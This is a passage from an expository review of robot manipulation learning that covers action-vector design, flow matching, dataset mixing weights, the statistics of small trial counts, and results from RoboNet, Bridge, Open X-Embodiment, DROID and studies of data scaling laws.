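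The main alternative is to use the same long action vector for every robot, with zeros in the places a robot doesn't need. *π0* (2024) uses 18 numbers, enough for two six-jointed arms, two grippers, a mobile base and a torso that moves up and down. MolmoAct2 uses 32. In MolmoAct2 and several other models, a mask removes the unused places from the training loss, so the policy isn't rewarded for predicting zeros.

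Padding makes the vectors equally long, but the fifth number may still describe an elbow on one robot and a wrist on another. *Beyond Data Scaling* therefore shares only the gripper slots between robots and gives incompatible arms separate slots in the vector. *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026) groups slots by body part, so many robots provide training data for the left-arm slots, but only robots with fingered hands provide it for the hand slots.

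Qwen-RobotManip, which ranked first among general-purpose policies on the real-robot benchmark RoboChallenge, uses 80 places. Each of the two arms has 29: seven for joint angles, nine for the gripper's position and orientation, one for how far the gripper is open, and 12 for fingers. The remaining 22 are spare, for parts such as a mobile base.

Robots that need different motions can still push shared parameters in different directions during training, according to *Being-H0.5* (2026). This can slow learning or produce an average that suits neither robot. To address this, the paper adds small adjustable modules tied to positions in the action vector, so two robots with the same arm but different hands share the arm's modules and keep separate ones for their hands.

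### Generating continuous actions

*Physical AI* explains that action bins let VLAs train on robot and web data with the same loss, without adding new parts to the vision-language model. OpenVLA replaced the 256 least-used tokens in its language model's vocabulary with action bins. However, binning rounds the action values, and predicting them one at a time is slow for a robot that needs many actions per second.

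Ghosh and colleagues compared ways of generating actions on a WidowX arm, with 40 trials for each. The small version of Octo, which generates continuous actions by diffusion, succeeded in 83% of trials. A version that chose each action value from 256 bins succeeded in 18%, moving decisively but often missing the grasp. A version that output a single action and minimised squared error succeeded in 35%. It moved slowly and hedged, as expected of a policy that averages different ways of doing a task. How much bins hurt performance probably depends on the rest of the model, because OpenVLA also uses bins and beat Octo in later tests on the same type of arm.

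π0, MolmoAct2 and Qwen-RobotManip use flow matching, a relative of diffusion. Let a be the sequence of actions the person took, ε random noise of the same shape, and t a number between 0 and 1. Training mixes the two:

x = (1 − t)ε + ta

The policy receives x, t and the observation, and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the person's actions. To generate actions, it starts from pure noise and takes a few steps along the predicted direction, ten in π0 and four in Qwen-RobotManip. This produces a sequence of unrounded actions, 50 at a time in π0. A smaller network called an action expert makes these predictions using information from the vision-language model.

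MolmoAct2 combines both approaches. It first learns to predict compressed action tokens alongside text, and only then gains an action expert for continuous control.

### Labels, prompts and the camera's frame

Some 2026 models receive prompts containing information that RT-X left the policy to infer. MolmoAct2's prompt names the robot setup and the control mode, such as absolute joint positions or relative gripper movements. Qwen-RobotManip's prompt gives the robot's name, the recording speed, and the side from which the camera views the arm. Its team omits the name and speed from some training examples so that the policy can still work without them.

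Qwen-RobotManip also takes in earlier images and actions from the same attempt, which show how that robot responds to commands. When training always supplied the latest history, the policy learned to copy its last actions. Its training loss was low, but it performed tasks poorly. Drawing the history from random points in the attempt prevented the copying.

Even when a label identifies the coordinate frame, the same movement has different numbers in different datasets. Qwen-RobotManip expresses gripper movements relative to the camera, so two grippers that move right in their images have similar numbers, wherever each robot's base is. This requires calibrated cameras in both training and use, which is a problem for much of DROID. When the calibration is missing, Qwen-RobotManip uses movements relative to the robot's base instead, and the policy receives a marker indicating which frame applies.

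*One Policy, Many Embodiments* (2026), from Xiaomi and the University of Macau, uses a shared policy to predict how the wrist and the point between the fingers will move in the camera's frame. A separate module converts that motion into commands, using the robot's geometry and the camera's position. People also have wrists and fingers, so videos of them can train the shared policy.

The Qwen team argues that without such alignment, adding data makes recordings from different robots interfere with one another. *Improving Cross-embodiment Transfer in Latent Action Models with Action-Similarity Supervision* (2026) offers some support. When data was scarce, policies trained on plain padded actions did worse than those trained on latent actions, which are compact codes that a model learns from changes between video frames.

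### How much of each dataset the policy sees

Training on several datasets requires a rule for mixing them, even if they are perfectly aligned. A dataset's mixture weight is the share of training examples that comes from it. Octo and OpenVLA use a batch size of 2,048, so a dataset with a weight of 10% supplies about 205 examples per batch.

The simplest way to combine datasets is to sample each in proportion to its size, but then a few large sources dominate. In the Xiaomi collection, one simulated dataset accounts for 57% of the recorded hours and DROID for less than 2%. Sampling by hours would draw most training examples from that simulated dataset, regardless of how varied its data is.

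π0 reduces this imbalance by weighting each combination of task and robot by n^0.43, where n is its number of samples. If one combination has 100,000 samples and another has 1,000, proportional sampling gives the smaller one 1% of the examples. Under π0's rule it gets about 12%. Each of its samples then appears about 14 times as often as a sample from the larger set, which increases the risk of memorising them.

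Ghosh and colleagues used their own judgement to sort the 25 datasets used to train Octo. They doubled the weight of those with more varied tasks and places, and reduced the weight of a few with many repetitive episodes. Octo's pretraining was still much narrower than its list of datasets suggests. Google's RT-1 data, a Kuka dataset and Bridge together supplied 51% of the training examples, while eight other datasets supplied about 2.5% between them.

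OpenVLA reused Octo's dataset mixture weights and added DROID at 10%. The policy's accuracy at predicting DROID's actions stayed low, so the team removed DROID for the last third of training and suggested that its variety might need a larger weight or a larger model. The OpenVLA policy in the carrot trials was therefore built on a model whose pretraining ended without DROID, the dataset with the most scenes. By contrast, a filtered version of DROID makes up 27% of MolmoAct2's pretraining examples.

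## What did the datasets' own experiments show?

The teams that built these datasets also trained policies on them and tested the policies on real robots. These experiments were the first evidence on whether wider coverage makes policies less brittle. Most gave each policy only ten attempts per task, so many of the reported differences could be due to chance.

### What ten attempts can show

A policy that succeeds half the time in the long run has about a one-in-six chance of succeeding at least seven times in ten. A score of seven out of ten therefore doesn't mean that the policy's true success rate is close to 70%. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit a score reasonably well. For k successes in n attempts, with p = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

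[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For seven successes in ten, the numerator is 0.892 ± 0.343 and the denominator is 1.384, so the interval runs from 40% to 89%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the interval for every score out of ten. The interval is 0% to 28% for no successes and 72% to 100% for ten.

Comparing two policies is harder, because luck affects both scores. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 attempts and another in 11 of 17, and there is still an 11% chance that the second is better. As a rough guide, if two equally good policies with true success rate p get n attempts each, their observed rates will differ by less than 1.96√(2p(1 − p)/n) about 95% of the time. The margin is widest when p is 50%:

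| Attempts per policy | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference that luck could explain (percentage points) | 44 | 31 | 25 | 18 | 14 |

*Physical AI* calculates that reliably telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 attempts per policy. *RoboLab* (2026) points out that an average over several tasks is much more precise than the result for any one task, because it rests on more attempts. But attempts that share an operator or a setup may not be independent, which would widen the real margins of error. Testing both policies from similar starting positions, as some of these teams did, narrows them.

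Some laboratories now test more thoroughly. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), measuring one success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 attempts, and a team at the Toyota Research Institute runs 50 attempts per task and condition in blind tests. The dataset papers came out before such thorough testing was common.

### Adding shared data to a robot's own

Dasari and colleagues tested whether pretraining on RoboNet helps a model adapt to a new robot. They removed one robot's recordings from the dataset, trained a video-prediction model on other robots' recordings, and fine-tuned it on 300 to 400 random trajectories from the removed robot.

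The robot then used the model to move objects that weren't in the training data. An operator marked a point on the object and the place where it should go. A planner sampled 600 action sequences, predicted where each would move the point, and refined the best ones over three rounds. The robot carried out the first action of the resulting plan, took a new picture and planned again. An attempt succeeded if the object ended up covering most of the goal.

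| Training data | Kuka | Franka | Baxter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300–400 trajectories from the target robot | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| 1,800 (Kuka) or 8,000 (Franka) from the target robot | 30% | 35% | not tested |
| Other RoboNet robots, then 300–400 from the target robot | 40% | 40% | 58% |
| Sawyer only, then 300 from the target robot | not tested | not tested | 83% |

With RoboNet pretraining, 400 trajectories did slightly better than 1,800 from the Kuka or 8,000 from the Franka. Dasari and colleagues don't state how many attempts these percentages are based on, but the smallest possible numbers are 10 for the Kuka, 20 for the Franka and 12 for Baxter. If those are right, each of the two leads is a single success, so it is safer to say that 400 trajectories plus RoboNet matched the larger sets. The advantage over training on the same few hundred trajectories without RoboNet is more secure. Across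 the three robots, it would be 19 successes against 9, in 42 attempts each.

Baxter succeeded in 83% of 12 attempts after pretraining on data from the Sawyer alone, and in 58% of 12 after pretraining on data from all the other robots in RoboNet, including the Sawyer. Dasari and colleagues note that the Sawyer looks more like Baxter than the other robots do. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be luck, but a second test also favored Sawyer-only pretraining. When the team fitted a Sawyer with an unfamiliar gripper, objects ended up an average of 9.8 cm from the goal after Sawyer-only pretraining, 14.7 cm after pretraining on all of RoboNet, and 17 cm with no pretraining.

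Ebert and colleagues tested a more ordinary case, in which a new user had the same kind of robot, a different toy kitchen and 50 demonstrations per task. Training on the user's demonstrations and the Bridge data together worked much better in their tests than pretraining on Bridge. On tasks that Bridge already contained, policies trained on the combined data succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 28% for the user's demonstrations alone and 14% for the Bridge data alone.

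For ten tasks that Bridge did not contain, adding Bridge to the training data raised average success from 22% to 50%. Each policy made 100 attempts, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. In another test, a robot in a new kitchen attempted a task that people had demonstrated only in the Bridge kitchens. Adding demonstrations of other tasks from the new kitchen raised success from 30% to 44%. It takes about 90 attempts per policy to distinguish a gain of that size from luck.

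Results on the ten new tasks varied widely around the average, and only six tasks improved. Putting a brush in a pot went from no successes in ten attempts to nine, and putting a pear in a bowl went from one to five. Turning an orange pot upright fell from six to five, and picking up a screwdriver from a tool chest never worked. Ebert and colleagues suggest that Bridge helped when the objects, motions and surroundings resembled those in the dataset. The pear looks like the vegetables in the data, but all of the pots in the data are metal and nothing there resembles a tool chest. They offered these explanations after seeing the results, and said they couldn't predict in general when transfer would succeed.

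O'Neill and colleagues tested the same idea on a larger scale with Open X-Embodiment, making about 3,600 attempts on six robots. On five small datasets, they compared RT-1-X with the method that each dataset's creators had developed for their own data. RT-1-X did better on four of the five, and its average success rate was 50% higher in relative terms, as in a rise from 40% to 60%. The gain reflects a change in policy design as well as data, because the original methods were not RT-1.

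On the Bridge and Google robots, where data was already plentiful, the small RT-1-X policy did no better than an RT-1 policy trained only on data from the robot being tested. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to underfitting. The much larger RT-2-X did better than both.

In nearly all of these tests, the robot had some training data from the place where it was working. The results show that shared data helps a robot that has little data of its own, as when a laboratory starts a new project. They provide much less evidence about how well the robot works after someone moves the camera.

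### New cameras, kitchens and laboratories

Dasari and colleagues did move the camera. They trained one model on a single view and another on 90 views, then gave both the same five object-moving tasks from a familiar view and from a new one. They measured how far the object ended up from its goal:

| Model | Familiar view | New view | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one view | 14.8 cm | 23.2 cm | 8.4 cm |
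| Trained on 90 views | 9.0 cm | 16.2 cm | 7.2 cm |

The model with more views was better from both positions. But moving the camera still worsened its result by 7.2 cm, almost as much as the other model's. It was therefore hardly less brittle by the measure used earlier, the loss caused by a change. Its 7 cm advantage at the new view is slightly smaller than the margin of error implied by the paper's standard errors, about 7.6 cm, though testing both models on the same tasks makes the advantage more credible.

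The 90-view model also moved objects to within 14.4 cm of the goal in surroundings very different from its training data. Dasari and colleagues report no result for the single-view model there, so we can't tell whether the extra views helped. They found that handling a new robot arm required at least some new data.

Ebert and colleagues' result of 14% is an early measurement of the same kind for kitchens. Their policy was trained on data for the tasks from other toy kitchens, but none from the test kitchen. At that point, shared data alone was not enough for a new kitchen, even one built from similar toys.

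Walke and colleagues tested BridgeData V2 more broadly, with six learning methods. Four received a picture of the desired result (a goal image), and two received a written instruction. One of these two was RT-1, this time trained on BridgeData V2. The team gave each method ten attempts at each of eight tasks from the training data and six new ones. Researchers at a second institution then built the same robot setup and repeated three of the familiar tasks without collecting any training data.

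| Method | Familiar tasks | New tasks | Three tasks, first laboratory | Same three, second laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, goal image | 49% | 60% | 30% | 13% |
| Diffusion, goal image | 49% | 55% | 23% | 13% |
| Action chunking, goal image | 41% | 28% | 3% | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning, goal image | 42% | 52% | 13% | 20% |
| Behaviour cloning, instruction | 23% | 8% | 13% | 3% |
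| RT-1, instruction | 49% | 50% | 47% | 40% |

Four of the six methods scored higher on new tasks than on familiar ones. The two sets of tasks differed, and some of the new ones were probably easier, such as putting a spoon on a cloth instead of balancing one block on another, so the difference between the first two columns doesn't measure a generalization gap. The scores do show that these policies could often do something useful with an object or in an environment that was missing from the data.

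The results for individual tasks show a stronger pattern. RT-1 succeeded in 25 of 30 attempts with familiar objects in a new environment, but in only 5 of 30 with new objects. The simplest goal-image method fell much less, from 21 to 15. Walke and colleagues explain that the methods using instructions had no training examples connecting the new objects' names to what the camera showed. A goal image avoids this problem because it shows the object. RT-1's drop is too large to be due to chance, though the tasks in the two groups also differed in other ways.

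The second laboratory differed somewhat in camera position, lighting, robot setup and individual objects. RT-1's success rate was 7 percentage points lower there, and the simplest goal-image method's was 17 points lower. With 30 attempts per laboratory, luck could explain either drop, so the difference is weak evidence that RT-1 is more robust. Two of the other methods improved. Across all six methods, successes fell from 39 to 30 out of 180, which could also be luck. Several methods failed so often in the first laboratory that their success rates could not fall much further. The results do show that RT-1 completed 12 of 30 attempts in another laboratory without any data from it.

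### New skills with no gain in robustness

O'Neill and colleagues ran two further tests on the Google robot. The first used unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and environments, as in the original evaluation of RT-2, the policy they built RT-2-X on. The second, which they called emergent skills, used objects and skills that were missing from the Google robot's data but present in the Bridge data, which came from a WidowX arm. Some of these tasks depended on a preposition, such as whether to put an apple on a cloth or move it near the cloth.

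They compared seven versions of the policy, in two sizes (5 and 55 billion parameters). "History" means the policy receives a short sequence of recent images instead of only the current one.

| Version | Robot data | Size | History | Web data | Skills from another robot | Unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. RT-2 | Google robot only | 55B | no | before and during robot training | 27.3% | 62% |
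| 2. RT-2-X | all | 55B | no | before and during | 75.8% | 61% |
| 3. RT-2-X | all except Bridge | 55B | no | before and during | 42.8% | 54% |
| 4. RT-2-X | all | 5B | yes | before and during | 44.4% | 52% |
| 5. RT-2-X | all | 5B | no | before and during | 14.5% | 30% |
| 6. RT-2-X | all | 5B | yes | none | 0% | 1% |
| 7. RT-2-X | all | 5B | yes | before only | 48.7% | 47% |

Versions 1 and 2 differ only in their robot data. Adding data from other robots nearly tripled success with the borrowed skills, but it made no measurable difference to unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and environments. O'Neill and colleagues summarise the borrowed-skills result as roughly threefold "generalization improvements", which could easily lead someone who read only the summary to think that pooling had made the robot three times better at coping with a new room.

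The gain in skills is probably real. The table doesn't show how many attempts were made, but 27.3% and 75.8% match 9 and 25 successes in 33 attempts. The 95% intervals would then be about 15% to 44% and 59% to 87%, which don't overlap. Removing Bridge cut success to 42.8%, which supports the view that much of the benefit came from the WidowX data. This also fits the coverage hypothesis, since Bridge was the part of the pool that covered these tasks.

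The lack of any gain in the last column is less certain, because even with 100 attempts per version, a true change of more than ten points could be missed by chance. O'Neill and colleagues weren't surprised by the result, since RT-2 already handled such changes well because of its vision-language model. If they are right, web images had already supplied most of the variety that other robots' recordings could add, and a policy without web training might have gained more.

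The remaining versions partly support this explanation. Versions 6 and 7 differ only in whether training started from a web-trained model. Success under unfamiliar conditions was 47% with that starting point and 1% without it. The policy without web training also failed at every borrowed skill, so it had not really learned to control the robot. The comparison shows that a network this large needs web pretraining, but it doesn't isolate the effect of web data on robustness. Continuing to mix in web data during robot training made little difference (versions 4 and 7).

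Using a larger model and giving the model recent images both improved scores under unfamiliar conditions. Without recent images, the larger model scored 61% and the smaller one 30%. Adding them raised the smaller model's score to 52%. O'Neill and colleagues compared the larger model with this improved version of the smaller one, which makes the effect of size look smaller. The recent images may have helped the policy infer how the arm responds to commands, but the experiment didn't test this.

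In this table, a larger model, recent images and web pretraining each improved performance in unfamiliar conditions more than data from other robots did. Later studies examine those sources of robustness separately.

### Distractors and new objects in the DROID tests

Khazatsky and colleagues tested six tasks in laboratories, an office and a home kitchen. For each task, they collected demonstrations at the test site and trained three diffusion policies, one on those demonstrations alone, one on an equal mix of them and DROID, and one on an equal mix of them and Open X-Embodiment. Each policy made ten attempts under familiar conditions and ten at a changed version of the task.

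| Task | Local demonstrations | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Close a waffle maker | 70 | several distractor objects |
| Put a bag of chips on a plate | 50 | a different brand of chips, or an apple and an orange as distractors |
| Put an apple in a pot and cover it | 60 | an extra plate |
| Put food in a toaster oven and close it | 150 | new objects to toast |
| Put an eraser in a drawer and close it | 50 | a calculator, three markers and a clip on the desk |
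| Cook lentils | 50 | several distractor objects and a moved camera |

The policies trained with DROID beat the next best method by an average of 22 percentage points across the tasks under familiar conditions and 17 under changed ones. With about 60 attempts per method, luck could explain a difference of up to 18 points, so the first gain is fairly secure and the second is borderline.

Training with DROID made the policies better at their tasks, including when a distractor was present, but these averages don't show that it made them less brittle. If the same method came second in both conditions, training with DROID raised success slightly more when nothing had changed, and the drop in success from familiar to changed conditions would be about five points larger than for the runner-up.

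The comparison with Open X-Embodiment is also hard to interpret. Khazatsky and colleagues got better results from about 40,000 DROID trajectories than from 400,000 Open X-Embodiment trajectories, but they ran every test with the same arm, gripper and camera arrangement used to record DROID. Most of the Open X-Embodiment trajectories show other robots. DROID's advantage could come from its varied scenes, from the matching robot, or from both.

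The changes were narrow. Five of the six tasks involved distractors or a new object, and only the lentil task included a moved camera, together with distractors. None of the tests changed the room, the table, the lighting or the wording of the instruction. The experiments therefore barely tested whether DROID's varied rooms, lighting and viewpoints helped. Every policy had demonstrations from the place where it was tested, so none had to work in an unfamiliar room, which Khazatsky and colleagues list as an open problem.

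The position of the distractors also mattered. In the eraser task, objects inside the drawer made all the policies fail, although a person would simply put the eraser in beside them. The detailed procedure reports this failure and lists only distractors on the desk, while the main description mentions distractors both on the desk and in the drawer.

### More variety with the same amount of data

In most of these experiments, the broader dataset was also larger, so it is unclear which property helped. For example, Walke and colleagues compared BridgeData V2 with an earlier collection of 13,000 trajectories and found that success rose from 5% to 65% on one unseen task and from 10% to 70% on another. Differences this large are very unlikely to be luck, but the new dataset had both more than four times as many trajectories and more environments (24 instead of 15).

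Two experiments separated the effect of variety from that of size. In the first, Walke and colleagues trained one policy on about 28,000 trajectories showing three skills (pick-and-place, pushing and wiping) and another on about 27,000 showing all 13. They tested both on an unseen pick-and-place task, and the policy trained on 13 skills did better. Its training data must have included fewer trajectories of the three basic skills, so practice at opening drawers or folding cloths apparently made up for less practice at the more relevant skills. But each policy made only 20 attempts at this one task, and a difference of up to about 30 percentage points could be luck. The data for the added skills may also have included more varied objects and surroundings.

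In the second experiment, Khazatsky and colleagues took the 7,362 trajectories from DROID's 20 most heavily recorded scenes and an equal number drawn at random from many scenes. They mixed each set with local demonstrations, trained policies on each mixture, and tested them on the changed versions of three tasks. The policies trained with the randomly drawn set did better. Because the robot, the collection method and the amount of data were the same, this is the most direct evidence in the five papers that variety itself makes a policy more robust.

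With 30 attempts per policy, the comparison can detect only large effects. A random sample of DROID also contains more tasks, objects, camera positions and operators than data from 20 scenes, so the result doesn't show which kind of variety mattered. Comparing two datasets also doesn't show how quickly the benefit grows or whether it levels off. Later experiments measured this by varying the number of places in steps.

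In RoboNet's Baxter test, the narrower dataset gave the better result, which seems to contradict DROID's finding. Both findings can be true, because DROID's scenes all show the robot that was later tested, while most of the variety that RoboNet added to the Sawyer data came from other robot bodies. Dasari and colleagues also suspected that their models were too small to learn from so many robots at once. The models that controlled the robots had between 5 and 75 million parameters and predicted even their own training videos poorly. On the Sawyer data, enlarging a model from 200 to 500 million parameters reduced its prediction error by about a fifth. The team didn't repeat the Baxter test with a larger model, so it is unknown whether one would have done better with all of RoboNet than with the Sawyer data alone.

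## How fast does robustness improve as places and objects are added?

To measure how quickly robustness improves with variety, researchers can train a series of policies, each on more places than the last, and test them all somewhere new. Lin and colleagues did this in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, using over 40,000 demonstrations and more than 15,000 attempts by a real robot.

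### One task in 32 places

No existing dataset showed a single task in enough places and with enough objects, so Lin and colleagues recorded their own. Their collectors used the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), a hand-held gripper with a camera. Software recovers the hand's movement by tracking the camera's position, and this worked for about 90% of the demonstrations. UMI needs no robot, so a person can carry it from room to room and start recording with little preparation. The trained policy controlled a Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper and a camera on its wrist.

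Most of the experiments used two tasks. In the first, the robot picks up a capped bottle, tips its mouth into a mug as if to pour, and sets the bottle down on a red coaster. In the second, it picks up a computer mouse and places it on a mouse pad facing forward, sometimes after nudging it straight.

For each task, the team varied the objects alone, the environments alone, or both together, with a different object in each environment. They recorded 120 demonstrations for each of 32 objects, environments or pairs. They trained diffusion policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 objects, environments or pairs, using either all the demonstrations or a fraction of them. This produced 21 policies per experiment.

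The team tested the policies only with new objects, in new environments, or both. The new objects were always of a familiar kind, such as another bottle. Each policy made 40 attempts. The testers ran all 21 policies in shuffled order from the same starting position, without knowing which was which, then moved the object and began again. They awarded up to three points for each stage of the task and divided the total by the maximum. Because a clumsy attempt earns partial credit, a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% success rate.

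### A power law for the remaining gap

Let X be the number of training environments, objects or pairs, and let Y be the gap between the policy's score and a perfect score of 1. Lin and colleagues found that their results roughly followed a power law:

Y = βX^(−α)

The fitted β is the gap the formula gives for a single environment, and α determines how fast the gap shrinks as environments are added. The table shows scores from policies trained on all available demonstrations. The last column is calculated from α.

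| Task | What varies | Score with 1 | Score with 8 | Score with 32 | Fitted gap Y | Increase in X that halves the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring | objects | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.825 X^(−0.703) | 2.7 times |
| Pouring | environments | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 1.180 X^(−0.844) | 2.3 times |
| Pouring | both | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 1.068 X^(−0.579) | 3.3 times |
| Mouse | objects | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.826 X^(−0.697) | 2.7 times |
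| Mouse | environments | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.827 X^(−0.466) | 4.4 times |
| Mouse | both | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.263 X^(−0.683) | 2.8 times |

Multiplying X by k multiplies the gap by k^(−α), so halving the gap requires k = 2^(1/α). For the mouse task in new environments, α is 0.466 and k is about 4.4. A team that had recorded in 8 rooms would need about 35 to halve the gap, and about 157 to halve it again. For pouring, going from 8 rooms to 18 would halve the gap.

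On both tasks, policies trained with eight objects scored about 0.8 on new objects, but policies trained in eight environments scored lower in new environments. Lin and colleagues conclude that new environments are harder than new objects when the training set is small. With 32 training objects or environments, the pouring policy did about equally well on new objects and in new environments. The team warns that scores from separate rounds of testing aren't directly comparable, so these comparisons are rough.

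Lin and colleagues used the last row of the table to estimate how much data a nearly perfect policy would need. Setting Y to 0.01, for a score of 0.99, gives 1,191 environment-object pairs, 37 times as many as they had tested. For pouring, the same calculation gives about 3,200 pairs. The team left the prediction for others to check, and six points are too few to show whether the line stays straight that far.

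The formula is slightly wrong at the low end. In three rows β is greater than 1, so the formula gives a negative score after training in a single environment.

### Why more demonstrations in the same place stop helping

Adding demonstrations without adding places soon stopped improving the scores. In one test, Lin and colleagues trained on between 64 and 6,400 demonstrations from 16 environments with four objects each. The pouring score rose from 0.48 with 64 demonstrations to 0.78 with 400, then was 0.78 with 800 and 0.73 with 6,400. The mouse score rose from 0.29 with 64 demonstrations to 0.66 with 800, and was 0.63 with 6,400.

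This is probably because the first few dozen demonstrations in a room already show how the hand should move. Another hundred in the same room add no variety in the surroundings, so the policy can still learn shortcuts specific to that room.

The scores also allow a comparison in which the total amount of data stays nearly constant. With about 450 demonstrations of the mouse task, the score on new objects in new environments depended heavily on how widely the team had spread them:

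| Environment-object pairs | Demonstrations per pair | Mouse score | Pouring score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 110 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 8 | about 55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 16 | about 28 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 32 | about 14 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

This is stronger evidence that variety helps than DROID's comparison of 20 scenes with many, because it covers four levels of variety and changes only the environments and objects, with the same task in every demonstration.

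Scores levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 pairs. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend recording 50 demonstrations in each of as many environments as possible, with a new object in each. Using several objects per environment helped only when there were few environments. Using four objects instead of one raised the pouring score from 0.14 to 0.36 with one environment, but made no difference with 16. The advice is for one task at a time, and more delicate tasks may need more than 50 demonstrations. DROID averages 135 trajectories per scene but divides them among many tasks, so few of its scenes are likely to contain 50 demonstrations of any one task.

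To check the recipe, the team applied it to folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people collected the data for both tasks in one afternoon. In eight new environments with new objects, the policies folded the towel in 87.5% of attempts and unplugged the charger in 90%. Success rates on the original tasks were 85% for pouring and 92.5% for the mouse. Each figure is based on 40 attempts, so the 95% interval for pouring is about 71% to 93%. Success also varied between environments. The pouring policy succeeded in all five attempts in four of them, but in only two of five in another.

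### The head start from pretrained vision

These policies didn't learn to see from 32 rooms alone. Their visual encoder, the part that turns a camera image into features, was DINOv2, a network already trained on a large collection of images. Lin and colleagues repeated the pouring experiment with other encoders, using half of the demonstrations from 32 pairs:

| Visual encoder | Score |
|---|---|
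| Large DINOv2, pretrained and then fully fine-tuned | 0.90 |
| Same network, no pretraining | 0.03 |
| Large DINOv2, pretrained but not adjusted for the task | 0.00 |
| Medium DINOv2, pretrained and fully fine-tuned | 0.81 |
| Small DINOv2, pretrained and fully fine-tuned | 0.66 |

The untrained encoder learned almost nothing useful from the same 32 places. So the power law describes how much additional places help a policy that can already recognise ordinary objects and surfaces. The third row shows that the pretrained encoder also had to adapt to the task. Enlarging the part of the policy that generates actions gave no improvement.

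### How far the result applies

Each policy in the study performs one task on one arm with one gripper. Lin and colleagues used only one learning method and didn't test whether robustness follows a similar curve as tasks or robot bodies are added. They expect that generalizing to new tasks would take data from thousands of tasks.

The fits are also too uncertain to justify their three decimal places. Each fit has six points, and each point comes from one selection of environments. The larger selections contain the smaller ones, so a different first room could have changed the slope.

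The formula also has no term for irreducible error, the part of the gap that no amount of data removes. If the gripper couldn't hold some of the bottles and this lowered the score by 0.03, the score would never exceed 0.97, but the fitted formula would still predict 0.99 with enough rooms. Lin and colleagues considered adding such a term but judged that six data points were too few to fit a third number.

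The camera's placement also limits the result. The camera was attached to the gripper during both recording and testing, so its position relative to the hand stayed almost the same. The test environments differed in lighting, background and distractors, but the experiment couldn't test a shift in the position of an external camera, which caused one of OpenVLA's worst failures in the carrot trials. The curves therefore don't show how many viewpoints a policy needs to handle such a shift.

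Lin and colleagues also didn't report scores in the training environments, so their results don't give a generalization gap in the sense used by Xie and colleagues. The results do limit how large the gap can be, because a policy that scores 0.96 in new rooms can score at most 0.04 higher in the training environments.

### From 3 homes to 104

Some later scaling studies plot prediction error, which is how much a policy's proposed actions differ from recorded ones. Others plot success in familiar settings, or success after something has changed. Only success after a change shows how fast robustness improves.

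*π0.5* (2025), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, measures how a model performs in new settings. The model, also called π0.5, is a VLA built on π0. The company trained versions of it on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version saw the same number of distinct samples, so those trained on more locations had more varied data but not more of it. Testers then used each version to control mobile robots in mock homes that were not in the training data. The robots put dishes in a sink, packed items into a drawer, put away laundry and made a bed.

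Average performance generally rose with the number of locations. The company published a graph but no fitted exponent, so the rate can't be compared directly with Lin and colleagues' results. Unlike Lin and colleagues, the company also trained a control version on data from the test homes. The version trained on data from 104 locations did about as well as the control, so by the company's own account, 104 locations removed most or all of the disadvantage of working in an unfamiliar home.

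That result depends on the rest of the training data, which included data from other robots and images from the web. Two other versions without this pretraining, one trained on data from the 104 locations and the other on data from the test homes, did significantly worse. Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model, *π0.5* (2025), describes the roughly 400 hours of mobile-robot data as a relatively accessible amount, but a team with only those 400 hours shouldn't expect the same result.

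"About as well" also leaves room for a real difference. In a related experiment in the paper, each policy made ten attempts per task, for a total of 40. If the company used the same number here and had scored each attempt only as a success or failure, chance could hide a difference of about 20 percentage points. Its scoring gives partial credit, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Even if the gap is small, the robot may still fail often. The paper mentions unfamiliar drawer handles and cabinets that were physically hard to open, and a policy can fail at those whether or not it has seen the house.

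In a second test, the robot had to pick up objects named in an instruction. It improved with more locations, and improved faster on new examples of familiar kinds of object than on new kinds. Every added home also brought new household items, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of places from that of objects.

### Faster for some changes than for others

Recording in a thousand real rooms is expensive, but simulation can test numbers that large. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) reports training policies to stack cups with a fixed total of 1,000 demonstrations, divided among 10 to 1,000 simulated worlds. The worlds differed in their layouts, backgrounds and versions of the objects. Success on 100 unseen scenes kept rising with the number of worlds, up to 1,000 worlds with one demonstration each. Gains from adding demonstrations within a fixed set of worlds levelled off, as they had for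 Lin and colleagues. The study measures success under shift, and its range comes close to the 1,191 pairs in Lin and colleagues' extrapolation. But a computer-generated variation of a scene probably adds less variety than another real kitchen, so the study is stronger evidence for the direction of the trend than for its rate.

The power law may not be the right shape. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) varies the number of different training objects for policies that receive a box drawn around the target object. It covers 76 policies for throwing away rubbish and fetching drinks, each with 480 attempts on unseen objects in an unseen environment. It again measures success under shift, with 12 times as many attempts per policy as in Lin and colleagues' study. More objects always helped, but by less each time, and exponential and saturating curves fitted the gap best. An exponential curve without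 a floor eventually falls much faster than a power law, while a saturating curve can level off short of a perfect score. Curves that are similar up to 32 objects can therefore give planners very different predictions for 1,000.

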